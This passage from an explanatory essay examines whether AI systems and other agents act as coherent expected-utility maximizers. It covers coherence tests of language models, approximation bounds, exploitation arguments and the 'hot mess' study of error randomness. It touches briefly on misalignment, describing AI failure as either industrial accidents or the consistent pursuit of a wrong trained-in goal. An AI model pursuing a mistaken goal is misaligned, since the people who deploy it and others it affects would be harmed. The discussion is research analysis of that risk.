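The test is very strict, though. One changed answer out of 20 can cause a dip, and if each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of the sequences would pass. But it is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that never chose the varying outcome would always pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its average choices hardly changed as the outcomes improved. It had also written the variants, which may have given it an advantage.

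The results don't support a simple link between coherence and model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%. All these models are older than the ones Potash tested. The choices of current models therefore seem to have a strong overall direction but many local contradictions, which a fitted utility function can easily hide.

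Few studies test models' probabilities and choices together. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. A model could therefore pass every Dutch book test on its stated probabilities and still act as if it had different ones.

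## Whether nearly coherent agents act like expected-utility maximizers

Suppose a test finds that an agent is only slightly incoherent, and we predict that it will act as an expected-utility maximizer would. This prediction relies on four premises:

1. The agent's departure from the axioms is small.
2. If the departure is small, some expected-utility function is close to the agent's own values.
3. Agents with nearly the same values behave in nearly the same way.
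4. An agent that maximized this expected-utility function would behave as we predict.

A test can reveal a large departure from coherence, but a good score doesn't rule out a larger one on questions the test left out. For example, GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent about stock returns until the query mentioned the user's gut feeling. If preferences are complete and transitive, and we have a limit on the departure that holds for every lottery, the theorems of Chambers and Echenique give a nearby expected-utility function.

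### From similar values to similar choices

If an agent's own values u and an expected-utility function v differ by at most δ on every option, choosing by v costs the agent at most 2δ. With a as the best option by u and b as the best by v,

u(b) ≥ v(b) − δ ≥ v(a) − δ ≥ u(a) − 2δ

The middle step holds because b is best by v. The same argument with u and v swapped shows that the agent's actual choice is within 2δ of the best by expected utility.

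Chambers and Echenique connect this to approximate optimization, in which people settle for an option that is not much worse than the best. They trace the idea to Herbert Simon in 1955. Economists can be suspicious of it because "not much worse" depends on the scale of utility. In the theorem on lotteries, the permitted shortfall comes from a violation that an experimenter can measure.

The limit of 2δ can't be improved in general. Suppose u gives two options 0.52 and 0.48, while v gives both 0.50. The two functions differ by 0.02 on each option, and a maximizer of v might pick the option that is 0.04 worse for the agent. But in the theorem on lotteries, u and v agree exactly on sure prizes, so v predicts choices among them correctly.

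We can also predict the agent's act if b beats every other option by more than 2δ according to v, because no error of the permitted size could then put another option ahead. Without such a lead, we may predict the wrong act even if we predict the value well. The agent with prospect-theory preferences in the Allais example finds $3,000 for sure as good as a 93.7% chance of $4,000. Expected utility therefore gives a 25% chance of $3,000 a value of 0.25 × 0.937 = 0.234, and a 20% chance of $4,000 a value of 0.200. It predicts that the agent will choose the chance of $3,000, but the agent values that option at 0.198 and chooses the chance of $4,000. By taking the predicted option instead, the agent would lose only 0.002 in value, equivalent to a fifth of a percentage point off its chance of $4,000.

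### Near ties, long plans and wide scales

If several options are within 2δ of the best, the agent might choose any of them, even if they have little else in common. Suppose v gives two towns values of 0.80 and 0.81 as sites for a company's new factory. With δ at 0.01, the company could choose either. The 2δ bound keeps the company's loss small but doesn't limit the effect on the towns, which is large.

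Small losses can also add up. If an agent makes 20 separate decisions and can lose 0.02 on each, it could lose 0.4 in total. An agent that chooses a whole plan at once loses at most 2δ on the plan, but δ itself may grow with the plan's length. Under the axiom of ε-reduction, each mixing of two lotteries adds an error of less than ε. A plan with ten successive chance events, each with two possible results, needs ten layers of mixing, so the gap between u and v is below 10ε. If ε is 0.02, δ could be 0.2 after ten events. After 25 events, δ could be 0.5, and the 2δ bound would allow a loss as large as the whole scale.

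Another problem is that the best and worst outcomes set the scale. Suppose someone would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10. On a scale from death at 0 to the best possible life at 1, $10 is then worth about a millionth, if the person's present life is near the top. With δ at 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.02, or $200,000 at the same rate. Almost every choice in an ordinary week involves less than that, so the bound doesn't constrain these choices.

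Under the bound, an agent with the same δ could also be indifferent between an ordinary day and the same day with a 1% chance of death. Narrowing the scale to everyday outcomes helps only if the agent's violations are smaller there too. If everyday outcomes span a thousandth of the full scale, a gap of 0.01 on that scale is ten times the everyday range. To predict everyday choices, we have to measure the agent's violations on everyday lotteries.

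### Whether exploitation makes agents coherent

Some writers on AI expect capable systems to become coherent, because such systems will not let others exploit their incoherence to take their money for nothing. Harris, summarizing Adam Bales's paper "Will AI avoid exploitation?", lists three claims that would make such systems predictable: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximizers do. Bales argues that all three are false.

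If a slightly incoherent agent accepts a trade only when u doesn't fall, the trade lowers v by at most 2δ. The same limit applies to the total loss from a round of trades with no chance events between them, because u never falls during the round. If the agent keeps trading as chance events occur, it can lose more, since each new round can lower v by up to another 2δ.

These losses can still be large in money. Suppose the prospect-theory agent has a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where it would receive $3,000. Before the game starts, a trader offers to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $3,950. The agent accepts because it slightly prefers the resulting 20% overall chance of $3,950 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If it reaches the second stage, the trader offers $2,100 for certain instead of the 80% chance, and the agent accepts. The two trades leave it $900 worse off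 if it reaches the second stage and no better off if it doesn't. On the scale from $0 to $4,000, its expected utility has fallen by only about 0.03.

An agent that thinks ahead can avoid this loss without changing its preferences. It would refuse the first trade because it would realize that it is going to accept the second offer, which leaves it with a 25% chance of $2,100.

Exploiting small departures from coherence may not be profitable. Suppose it costs a gambler $100 to find the right bets, and the agent will accept total stakes of at most $1,000. The gambler can profit only if the agent's neutral/sum rate of incoherence is above 0.1. Ann, whose rate is 0.005, would lose at most $5. Finding the bets can also be computationally intractable, and an agent can decline them. Exploitation should therefore be better at removing large, obvious incoherence than small or well-hidden incoherence.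 But an agent that declines the bets can still make bad decisions, because it still acts on the same credences.

Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that none of the theorems usually cited in this debate implies that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern losses, and Dutch book theorems constrain only credences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than another available policy, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

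Thornley concentrates on completeness, without which an agent can't be an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album, which isn't against its preferences because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last trade.

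For credences, the largest guaranteed loss equals the distance to coherence, so an agent that nobody can exploit is coherent. But if an agent's preferences are incomplete, safety from exploitation doesn't imply that they are close to an expected-utility maximizer's. Suppose an agent considers an album neither better nor worse than any sum from $100 to $10,000. No single price for the album describes the agent's preferences, yet Thornley's policy protects the agent from exploitation.

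In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that agents face pressure to become more coherent, not that they must become fully coherent. The pressure could come from agents reforming their own preferences, from designers or selection processes that favour coherence, or from competition in which coherent agents do better. She doesn't know how strong these pressures are. She notes that humans still make the incoherent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, but that well-designed machines have sometimes made much faster progress than evolution.

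### Whether maximizing expected utility means pursuing a goal

Knowing that an agent is perfectly coherent may not help us much in predicting its behaviour. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that we shouldn't infer from an agent's coherence that it pursues goals. As Grace reconstructs his argument, even a robot that only twitches on the ground maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So knowing that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

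If an outcome can be an entire history of the world, every agent's behaviour fits some utility function exactly, so its distance from expected utility is always zero. Experiments avoid this by fixing the outcomes in advance, usually as amounts of money, and often by assuming that more is better. A small distance is informative only under such restrictions.

Grace replies that the important question is which behaviour coherence makes more likely, and that the answer depends on the agent's actual motives. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. If the program really prefers to save money, it and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted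 exactly this sequence of purchases.

She expects such changes to leave an agent with similar aims but less waste. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on an exchange rate in between rather than develop an unrelated goal. This is plausible for systems that already pursue money, points or clicks, and it gives some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from them. It doesn't support precise predictions, because we don't know how strong the pressure is or what preferences would result.

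### Whether more capable systems are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectures that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. To test this, he asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models. Five of them ranked the list by intelligence and six others by coherence, which he described partly as how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, both among living creatures and among organizations and models, each taken separately.

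The scientists disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive rather than definitive. He also notes that crows might seem less coherent than sea anemones only because we understand fewer of the crows' actions.

A less coherent agent may also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples while this share falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent becomes twice as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. The question about influence is better for judging how much harm a system could do.

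Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something different, the randomness of language models' mistakes. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

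Their measure for programming tasks can be expressed in terms of pass rates. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test in a share q of attempts, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, equals the pass rate q. For a task with many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that, if we pick a failure at random, another attempt would pass the same test.

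Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question or programming task into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

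Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The increase on the hardest questions may partly reflect better performance. For example, a small model that always fails a programming test has an error-incoherence of 0, while a larger one that passes half the time has 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. However, the networks chose every step without randomness, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

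Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that variance can make up nearly all of the error when the error is tiny, and that a rock would count as extremely coherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets, and they expect that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias will dominate as the system becomes more capable. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about whether retrying will fix a mistake, but weak evidence about whether a system has a stable goal.

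"Coherence" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a system can be coherent in one sense but not in another:

| System | Fits a utility function over the stated outcomes | Pursues an ordinary goal | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock that never does its assigned task | Yes | No | 0 |
| A trader who repeats the same losing cycle of swaps every day | No | Yes, but wastefully | 0 |
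| A chess program that finds the right move 90% of the time in every position | Nearly | Yes | 0.9 |

### Which predictions survive

Random mistakes make long plans harder to predict even when an agent's underlying values are coherent. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is only 37%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. But an agent usually can't take several real actions and average them, because many actions are irreversible.

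Suppose a company uses a slightly incoherent program to choose suppliers, and the value it assigns each offer is within 0.01 of an expected-utility function that scores the worst available offer 0 and the best 1. If the program picks the offer it values most, we can predict that each choice will be within 0.02 of the best by that function. We can't predict which supplier it will pick when several offers are that close. After 100 orders, we may not be able to predict even the value of the offer it picks, because each choice affects which suppliers stay in business and what they offer next.
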